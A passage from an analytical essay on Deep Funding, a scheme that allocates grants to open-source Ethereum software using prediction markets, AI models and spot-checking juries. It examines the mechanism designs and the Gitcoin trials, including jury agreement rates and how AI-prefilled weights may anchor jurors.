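Vitalik Buterin's 2024 essay describes another version, which he credits to Hanson. A community has a trusted way to make judgements, but it is slow and expensive. For each question, the organisers open a prediction market, with a small subsidy, on what that process would decide. About 99.99% of the time, they use the market price instead of running the process. The other 0.01% of the time, they run it and pay the traders according to its verdict.

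It is hard to decide what to do with the bets on the unchecked questions. One of Buterin's three suggestions was to reverse the trades and refund everybody. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at a price that is 20 cents too low. The trade is worth $200 if the jury checks the question, but the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, so the expected profit is 2 cents, and the trader's money is tied up in the meantime.

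Buterin's second option was to settle the market by its own price, paying out as though the answer were yes if the average price was above 50 cents. This looks worse, because a buyer at 60 cents would almost always collect $1. Traders would therefore profit by guessing what other traders were about to do, and a group with enough money could push the price past 50 cents and collect the payout.

The third option was to pay nothing on unchecked questions. Contracts on both sides then lose value equally, and traders can still read the forecast by comparing the two prices. Yeung and colleagues built on this with conditional tokens. Each question has a token that pays 1/s dollars if the question is among the s questions the jury checks, and nothing otherwise. Exactly s tokens will pay, so a set with one token for every question is always worth $1, and anyone can buy or redeem a set at that price.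 A holder can split each token into an UP token and a DOWN token. If the jury checks the question and answers 0.7, the UP token pays 70% of the 1/s dollars and the DOWN token pays 30%.

With these tokens, the same money can back a prediction on every question. Suppose the jury will check one of 10,000 questions, and a trader correctly believes that every answer is 0.7 while the market prices them all at 0.5. The trader buys 500 full sets for $500 and, on each question, swaps 500 conditional tokens for 1,000 UP tokens. The UP tokens for the question the jury checks pay $700, a profit of $200 if the trades don't move the price. Making the same bets with a separate deposit for each question would have tied up $5 million.

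Abramowicz (2021) proposed a similar mechanism for compensation under climate legislation. The government would set aside a fund, perhaps $1 trillion, and intermediaries would buy people's claims on it. The government would then draw a few claims at random and divide the money among their holders in proportion to what those claims were worth. Buyers would have to value every claim carefully because any of them might be drawn.

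The tokens solve the problem of tied-up money, but they don't raise the reward for studying a single question, which is still 2 cents in the example. The design therefore suits a program that can apply one method to thousands of questions at almost no cost per question, but it gives nobody a reason to spend a day investigating an obscure library.

### What the price measures

Yeung and colleagues also claim that the market removes noise from the jury's scores. A small jury's score is the true value, which nobody can measure directly, plus any bias the jurors share, plus luck in who served and how they felt that day. Traders can't foresee the luck, so they set the price at the true value plus whatever bias they expect. If they can't foresee the bias either, the price should equal the true value. The organisers can make the bias harder to foresee by choosing the jurors late or keeping their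 names secret until trading stops.

Secrecy hides the quirks of individual jurors, but traders may still know the prejudices of the group the jurors come from. If Ethereum developers habitually overrate famous projects, a sensible trader will overrate them too. Deep Funding's organisers publish past jurors' answers so that entrants can train models on them, and these models will learn the jurors' bias along with their knowledge. Noise can also return at the last step because, under the proposal, the jury's own score would replace the market price for the projects it checks.

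The argument also requires the organisers to pick at random which questions to check, so that a question's answer doesn't affect whether it is checked. The authors compare the traders to students who must study every topic because any might be in the exam. But for the working system, they proposed checking projects whose prices had swung widely or whose weights someone had paid to have checked.

Paid checks can shift the price. Suppose that a project's originality score, the share of its credit that it keeps, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, for an average of 0.7. The developers of the software it was built from want a low score. They know the true figure, and they pay for a check 30% of the time if it is 0.5 but only 10% of the time if it is 0.9. Among checked cases the average is then

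(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.6.

Traders earn money only in those cases, so they will set the price at 0.6, and the project will receive too little even when nobody checks it. Checking volatile prices instead can miss a price that is steady but badly wrong, and it would give traders little reason to study projects whose prices rarely move.

Targeted checks do focus the jury's time on where the disputes and money are. *Scaling prediction markets with meta markets* describes a compromise Hanson suggested for law courts, in which markets predict the results of cases and judges hear only a random sample, weighted towards the uncertain ones. Another solution would be to pay traders only on randomly drawn questions and use the targeted checks to correct the payments to projects.

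Kleros, a service that settles disputes through randomly drawn jurors, used both kinds of check in a small test with real money. The only judge was Clément Lesaege, Kleros' technical chief and a co-author of the token design. According to Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, traders predicted the percentile at which each of 16 films would rank among all the films he had rated, and one deposit backed predictions on all 16. He would watch only five: the three with the highest prices, one drawn at random and one of his own choice.

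The three films with the highest prices were priced at 71, 70 and 67, but Lesaege rated them 27, 23 and 30, according to Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026). Those prices were too high by 43 points on average. The price of the random film was 17 points too high, and the price of the film he chose himself was 15 points too low. One would expect this pattern when checking the highest estimates, because some estimates are high only by mistake. Lesaege offered another explanation. He mostly remembers to rate films he liked, so an ordinary film ranks low among them. But that would inflate every price, and it doesn't explain why the top three were off by so much more. The test included only one random film, so it can't show which explanation is right.

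The market's average error was 32 points. ChatGPT's was 42 with only public information and 19 on Lesaege's own account, where it had his tastes in memory. Five films is a very small sample, but the difference suggests that knowing the judge's tastes helps a great deal in predicting his verdicts. It also lets traders foresee the judge's bias, so hiding the jury to keep bias out of the price may make the price a worse prediction of the jury's decision.

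### Following credit through the graph

Deep Funding applies these methods to a credit graph, a network in which the weight on each link is the share of one project's credit that belongs to another. Money given to Ethereum goes first to the projects it uses directly. Each of these keeps the part set by its originality score and passes the rest to the projects it was built from. Yeung and colleagues suggest a score of about 0.2 for the Brave browser, which is based on Google's Chromium, and 0.8 for Solidity, a programming language designed to depend on little else.

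Buterin's 2025 essay illustrates the arithmetic with ideas in place of software. In his example, the cypherpunk movement deserves 20.5% of the credit for Ethereum's philosophy. It passes on 60% of that, and 17.3% of what it passes on belongs to libertarian minarchism and anarchism. The same libertarian ideas also shaped Bitcoin's monetary philosophy, which has 19.5% of the credit, passes on 64.8% and owes them 20.1% of that. To find their total share, one multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results:

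0.205 × 0.6 × 0.173 + 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201 = 0.0467.

The libertarians would therefore get about $4.67 of every $100. (Buterin gives $4.66.)

Errors also multiply along a path. If all three numbers on a path are 20% too high, the result is 73% too high. A library that receives money through many paths is safer if the errors differ. Originality scores need extra care because each one affects everything further back. Raising a project's score from 0.8 to 0.9 increases its own share by only an eighth, but halves the money for everyone whose work it used, from 20% to 10% of what the project receives.

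The graph also has to contain the right links. Developers complained to the organisers that some dependencies were missing and others were irrelevant. Yeung and colleagues would let anyone propose a link by posting a bond. Only the 128 most valuable links into a project would receive money, and anyone whose proposed link fell outside that group would lose the bond.

### Who judges, and what they see

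Jurors in the first trial were invited and compared random pairs. For a 2026 round at Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, Allan Niemerg built a new voting site open to anyone with a registered Ethereum name. Each juror picks the three projects they consider most valuable and receives seven more at random. Jurors can swap any of the seven for another project, and they can skip comparisons. Niemerg writes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that he wanted the most data on the projects likely to receive the most money. But this design makes famous projects come up more often, and an entrant who expects that can neglect the others.

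The organisers learn most about which list is better from close comparisons, since nearly every list will get the easy ones right. Close comparisons are also the least reliable. In *deepfunding jury analysis*, kronosapiens (2025) found that two jurors chose the same project 89% of the time in a varied set and 63% in a set of similar projects.

The site shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project, which they liked. It also shows an AI's suggested answer with its reasons, which Niemerg meant as a reference point. But he based the suggestion on weights that Gasquez had produced, and told the model to disagree with them less than 10% of the time. Gasquez has competed in Deep Funding, so a juror who defers to the suggestion rewards other entrants for agreeing with a rival.

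The problem is more serious for the links between projects and their dependencies, where developers see a table that an AI has already filled in and correct perhaps four to seven entries. The same AI's weights supply the market's opening prices, so if a developer leaves an entry unchanged, a trader who left its opening price unchanged will look accurate even if the AI was wrong. Asking developers for their own figures before showing them the table would give a more independent check, although Niemerg found that developers struggled with long, unsorted lists.

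A committee of three then decides which jurors' answers count, accepting only those with strong written reasons. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, two of its members belong to the Dev Tools Guild, whose software competes for the money. The third helps to run the round, and the round's operators put their own project on the list of recipients. The operators call the committee a stopgap and have asked for a better design. Until they find one, the committee has much the same power as someone who hand-picks the jurors.

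### Challenges and private data

Anyone who thinks a weight is wrong may bet against it or pay for a jury to check it. Yeung and colleagues intend this challenge rule mainly as a deterrent and expect few people to use it. The rule should work best for large sums. A developer due $20 won't pay several jurors to spend up to 20 minutes each checking a weight, so small projects need the random checks more.

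The operators also argue that cheating loses money, but their argument leaves out the grant money a cheating project would keep. In their example, a project due $35,000 has a true originality score of 80%, so it should keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000. If it buys its own UP tokens until the price reaches 100%, and the jury then scores it at 80%, each token pays only 80 cents. A project that buys 1,000 tokens at an average of 90 cents therefore loses $100 on them, but it gains $7,000 if the inflated price stands. The protection comes from other traders, who can profit by pushing the price back down if they have time. Gasquez warns that a project might push the price up at the last minute. Averaging prices over a period, as Hanson suggests for his related contest, would make that more expensive.

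Buterin has also proposed a way to use private data, such as a company's contracts or the details of a job application. Entrants would submit programs instead of answers. The programs would run on the data inside a sealed system, built from secure hardware or cryptography, that releases only their answers. The jurors would still have to see some of the data to judge the sample, but a few people are easier to bind to secrecy than an open crowd of entrants. The answers could also leak information, since a program could hide a name in the last digits of a long list of numbers. Rounding the answers would reduce how much a program could hide this way.

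## What the Deep Funding trials found

In December 2024, Buterin gave $250,000 to try Deep Funding on the software that Ethereum depends on. According to Gitcoin's *DeepFunding*, $170,000 was for the projects, $40,000 for the model that best matched the jury's checks and $40,000 for the best models with published code. The organisers started from a map of more than 40,000 links between projects. They planned to announce results on 27 February 2025, according to *Deep Funding - a visual guide in 3 easy steps*.

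### A pilot that shrank

The schedule slipped and the task became smaller. Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement* describes a contest with a deadline of 10 May, in which entrants would weigh 34 core projects and more than 5,000 dependencies for a share of $50,000. The organisers later moved the deadline to 30 June and split the money into $30,000 for models and $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design (*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*). In the contest that finally produced a result, in late 2025, entrants only had to divide credit among 45 core projects. That contest could test whether AIs can predict a jury's view of a few dozen well-known projects, but not the larger claim that a small jury can oversee thousands of links.

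David Gasquez won the contest, which had 30 entries. He had nine language models compare pairs of projects, then turned their 612 answers into weights with the contest's own formula. He reported in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that he led the public ranking for most of the contest without using any of the jury's answers, and that adding them didn't improve his score. This is encouraging for the idea that AIs can supply the detail. But Gasquez also found that simply fitting weights to the published jury answers would have earned a place in the top three, so a high public rank didn't require much skill.

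Another entrant reported a score of 6.46 on answers the organisers had held back. If that is the average squared gap between logarithms, the typical error was a factor of about 13. A few extreme answers may account for much of this error. Without the score of an equal split for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the entrant's model had learned.

The operators say they used the winning weights to divide money through Drips, a service that splits payments among software projects. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding* lists the service's own app as the 45th recipient. The support recorded there is 5 USDC, about $5, and 5 units of another token. There appears to be no public record of where the $170,000 went.

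The organisers also ran a prediction market on the same jury's verdict. Traders staked more than $10,000. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The operators supplied about $44,000 of liquidity, the money that lets others trade at any time, and got back about $38,000. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* treats the $6,000 loss as the price of information, assuming that trading brought prices closer to the jury's scores. The loss gives that assumption some support, because an automated market maker generally loses money when traders move its prices towards the right answer, but it doesn't show how close the prices came to the jury's scores.

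The operators also found that prices hardly moved if they put in too much liquidity and swung wildly if they put in too little. A project's share therefore depended partly on this technical choice, which was unrelated to its merits.

### Forecasting a grant round

Gitcoin ran a faster experiment in spring 2025. Before donations opened in GG23, its 23rd round of grants, model builders had 36 hours to predict how $1.5 million would be divided. They submitted 11 models and competed for $10,000. Gasquez won again, with an error of 0.016, according to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*. The last-place model had an error of 0.034, and random guesses would have had an error of about 0.04.

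The organisers calculated the error by squaring the difference between each project's predicted and actual funding, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Scores this small make sense only if the organisers measured funding as a share of the total, so 0.016 means a typical miss of 1.6 percentage points. In a round with 100 projects, the average share would be only one percentage point. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat, and an equal split would have been a fairer comparison.

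The contest shows that models can forecast a grant round, which is different from judging what projects deserve. The most useful predictors included a project's number of contributors, how much each had given in the past, and its popularity online. Deep Funding is supposed to reduce the influence of popularity, so a model trained this way would predict the jury's opinion poorly.

The retrospective recommends such forecasts as a check on fraud. If a project receives far more than the models predicted, the operators can investigate whether someone used fake wallets to pose as many donors. The organisers ran a separate contest on detecting such wallets. The operators could also replace a suspicious result with the winning model's list, or choose among the lists from the models, the market and the jury. This would give them a lot of discretion, and the retrospective says nobody has yet worked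 out how to stop them from picking the list that favours their friends.

According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*, Buterin liked that Deep Funding rewards merit and leaves people in charge, but thought its design suited a "stable era". That design assumes that many people will agree to put their money into one mechanism. A commenter on the retrospective had a similar doubt, having seen no demand from funders for simulated rounds. The reply was that funding had dried up, which made demand hard to test.

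### From prizes to trading

During 2025 the organisers decided to set the weights with a market instead of a contest. This would remove the reward for duplicate entries. Yeung and colleagues also expected that traders could limit their bets to projects they understood, regular rounds would keep the weights current, and the organisers would have less work. Traders' stakes would also replace some of the prize money.

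Gasquez warned in notes that good modellers may stay away from a market because entering early can matter more than having a good model. Whoever first corrects a bad opening price takes most of the profit. The next round also did not save work as promised, because the operators had to offer trading credits and pay for another contest to find suitable recipients.

### $350,000 in grants, $1,500 in trades

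Gitcoin's 24th round, GG24, was the first in which the operators planned to let the market divide the money. The Ethereum Foundation and Gitcoin provided $350,000. The operators carried over 44 projects from the trial and collected 201 others. Of the new projects, they kept the 80 that the trial's winning model ranked highest, then removed those that were inactive or described themselves as apps, which left 53. The operators' own project brought the total to 98. Each project was a single code repository, so one analytics service was left out because it had split its code into three repositories and none ranked high enough alone.

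The winning model also set the opening prices for the 98 projects. The round covered 3,677 links from 83 of those projects to their dependencies.

When the operators reported on the round's progress, traders had traded only about $1,500, less than half a cent per dollar of grants. The two leading projects had 3.3% and 3.1% of the weight, about three times an equal share. With so little trading, those prices probably still reflected the winning model more than traders' corrections.

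The jury's data was also sparse. The operators had about 200 comparisons between core projects, so each project appeared in about four on average. They had 50 judgements of originality, roughly one for every two projects, and 240 judgements of dependencies.

The accompanying contest has so far shown little about accuracy. On 3 June 2026, while it was still open, the organisers published the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. One entrant had spent three months reducing his error, the total gap between his weights and the jury's, from 0.43 to 0.26. He then copied the published weights, gave the other 48 projects almost nothing and took first place with an error near zero, as he explained in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The final ranking should be more informative because it uses answers that the organisers held back. The entrant in third place was still waiting for that ranking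 after the contest closed on 19 June.

The operators said they would settle the market and set the payments at the end of GG25, Gitcoin's next round. As of December 2026, no public record appears to show that the $350,000 has reached the projects, that the market has settled, or how its prices compared with the jury's weights.

Gitcoin's published rules allow the operators to override the market's prices with their own judgement if they suspect manipulation. With so few trades, they would find it hard to tell manipulation from an honest but unusual opinion.

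### How far jurors agree

Counts of the trial's jury comparisons vary with what each author included. The operators reported 700 comparisons and had published 628 of them. Drips gives 629 from about 40 jurors, while Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the voting site, gives about 650 from 45 jurors. Gasquez analysed the 407 comparisons from 37 jurors that entrants could use.

A volunteer who had helped design the jurors' task analysed 611 earlier comparisons, which 51 jurors had made by March 2025. The agreement rates of 63% for similar projects and 89% for varied ones come from these comparisons. The first is based on 60 pairs of core projects and the second on 28 pairs of dependencies. Two people answering at random would agree half the time. With so few pairs, the 95% interval is about 51% to 75% for core projects and about 73% to 96% for dependencies.

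If jurors make independent mistakes, 63% agreement means that each picks the more widely favoured project about three times in four. That is enough to choose between entries given many comparisons, but at the low end of the interval jurors would have done little better than chance. The corresponding figure for dependencies is about 94%. The trial's payments depended entirely on the core projects, where agreement was weaker.

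The volunteer concluded that pairwise comparison was ready for wider use, and that organisers should ask for more and faster answers. Jurors spent a median of 2.8 minutes on core projects, and those who took longer didn't seem to make better decisions. The analysis used the gaps between votes to estimate thinking time, but those gaps included time spent typing reasons. Jurors may also have spent longer on harder pairs, which would hide any benefit from the extra time. Since nobody knows the right answers, the analysis could measure only whether the jurors' answers differed.

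The multipliers are less reliable than the choices. Gasquez removed one juror at a time and recalculated the weights. Removing one juror, who had made 17 of the 407 comparisons, changed the weights by 34% on average, while removing any other juror changed them by no more than 6%. He found no juror who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but the same juror's multipliers often contradicted each other. For example, a juror might rate A at three times B and B at twice C, but A at only twice C.

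One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity code. When Niemerg combined this with the other answers, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, he also reports that the jurors' median multiplier was 5, while the weights that best fitted all their answers had a median ratio of 1.8. He concludes that jurors exaggerate differences about threefold.

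But disagreement could produce the same gap. Jurors in his data disagreed about which project was better 40% of the time. Suppose that 60 jurors put A at five times B, and 40 put B at five times A. The average of the logarithms is then

0.6 × ln 5 − 0.4 × ln 5 = 0.32,

which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.4. Each juror may have reported a sincere opinion, and the combined ratio would still be far below 5. The organisers have considered dropping multipliers and asking only which project is better. They kept them because they feared that simple choices would spread the money too evenly and reward teams for splitting one project into several.

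### Ten minutes on a Sunday morning

Gasquez lists other problems besides noisy jurors. In the trial, one scoring formula gave 30% of the weight to the repository that holds proposals for changing Ethereum, which jurors found unreasonable. Collecting answers has also been slow and expensive. He doubts that pairwise comparisons can produce accurate weights for hundreds of projects, while the volunteer is optimistic about using them on a larger scale. The two assessments are easier to reconcile if a few jury answers are used only to choose between finished lists. The volunteer's evidence supports that use, and Gasquez's objection applies mainly to calculating every weight from the jury's answers.

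Gasquez's most basic question in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* (2025) is how anyone would know whether Deep Funding works. He asks whether its weights are better than those an expert could write down in ten minutes. To find out, he proposes collecting lists of weights from several methods, including a simple baseline, and seeing which agrees best with the jurors' comparisons.

The organisers could do much of this with the data they have. They could score an equal split, an expert's quick list, the opening prices and the final prices against the comparisons they held back. If the final prices did no better than the opening ones, the trading would have added nothing. This test would measure only agreement with the jurors, not whether the money had gone where it did the most good. It would also be misleading if the jurors had taken their answers from one of the methods being tested.

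### AI help for the jury

That danger is real in GG24, because Verdict, Niemerg's voting site, shows voters AI suggestions and pre-filled weights. There are strong reasons to offer this help, since few people know 98 projects well and the trial's lists of dependencies were full of irrelevant tools. Niemerg's AI agent searched the code to see which dependencies each project used, and reduced 13,099 links to 5,314 for $10 to $15. (He puts the share removed at 79%, but those counts imply 59%.) Several developers told him that the AI had nearly always identified the three to five most important dependencies. They also corrected it, for instance where a library mattered to future work that the AI didn't know about.

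But the AI estimates reach the jurors through the project summaries as well as the visible suggestions. To make each summary match the project's importance, Niemerg's software gave the language model the project's rank in Gasquez's weights. A juror who ignores the suggestion and reads only the summary is therefore still reading a description written to fit the ranking. Gasquez's model had also set the core projects' opening prices, so here too the jury and the market may agree only because they share a source.

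In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contestant explains that he treated Verdict's pre-filled weights as his strongest guide to the jury's decisions, because most jurors would probably change only a few. Another called his model "essentially a rank-calibrator"; 60% of its predictive power came from the order in which the AI had ranked a project's dependencies.

The three projects with published dependency weights give a rough idea of how much developers changed. The pre-filled weights differed from the jury's by a total of 1.037 across the three projects. Credit moved from one dependency to another counts twice in that total, so developers had moved about 17% of the credit on average. They may have left the rest alone because the AI was right, or because the figures were already there. The organisers could find out by giving some randomly chosen developers a blank table and hiding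 the suggestions from some jurors. Until they do, contest scores partly measure how well entrants predict Verdict's own AI.

People influence the answers too. Nearly all the judgements of dependencies came from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, who leads the programme, sat with developers and coached them through the site. He is also on the committee that decides which answers count.

### Making grant recipients judge

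Verdict's improvements didn't solve the shortage of jurors. Buterin shared the launch announcement, but after about three months only about 20 of the roughly 50 people who had logged in had completed the process. (The operators' report counts 50 evaluators.) Niemerg therefore proposes requiring each of the 98 projects to supply at least one juror before it can receive money. If each project's juror made ten comparisons, that would yield 980 comparisons of core projects, nearly five times as many as the operators had reported. It would also bring in people who know the software well.

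The objection is that these jurors would be judging their competitors. The weights add up to one, so a developer who marks down a rival raises everyone else's share, including their own. Developers could also agree to favour each other's projects. One juror with extreme multipliers moved the trial's results a long way, so manipulation might be worth the effort. The rule would also exclude valuable software whose maintainers are too busy to take part, and Gasquez says a good system should fund projects without requiring them to participate.

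The conflict of interest is much weaker for dependencies. Once the originality score has fixed how much a project keeps, its developers gain nothing directly by favouring one dependency over another, unless they also work on one of them. They are also usually the best people to ask about those dependencies. A sensible version of the rule would have developers judge their own project's dependencies and leave comparisons between core projects to people who aren't competing for the money.

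Those people would need a reason to do it, and the operators could pay them. The operators estimate that each question takes 2 to 20 minutes, so a full set of 13 takes between 26 minutes and a little over four hours. Gitcoin set aside $25,000 for a contest to attract more model builders, which would have been enough to pay 100 jurors $250 each.
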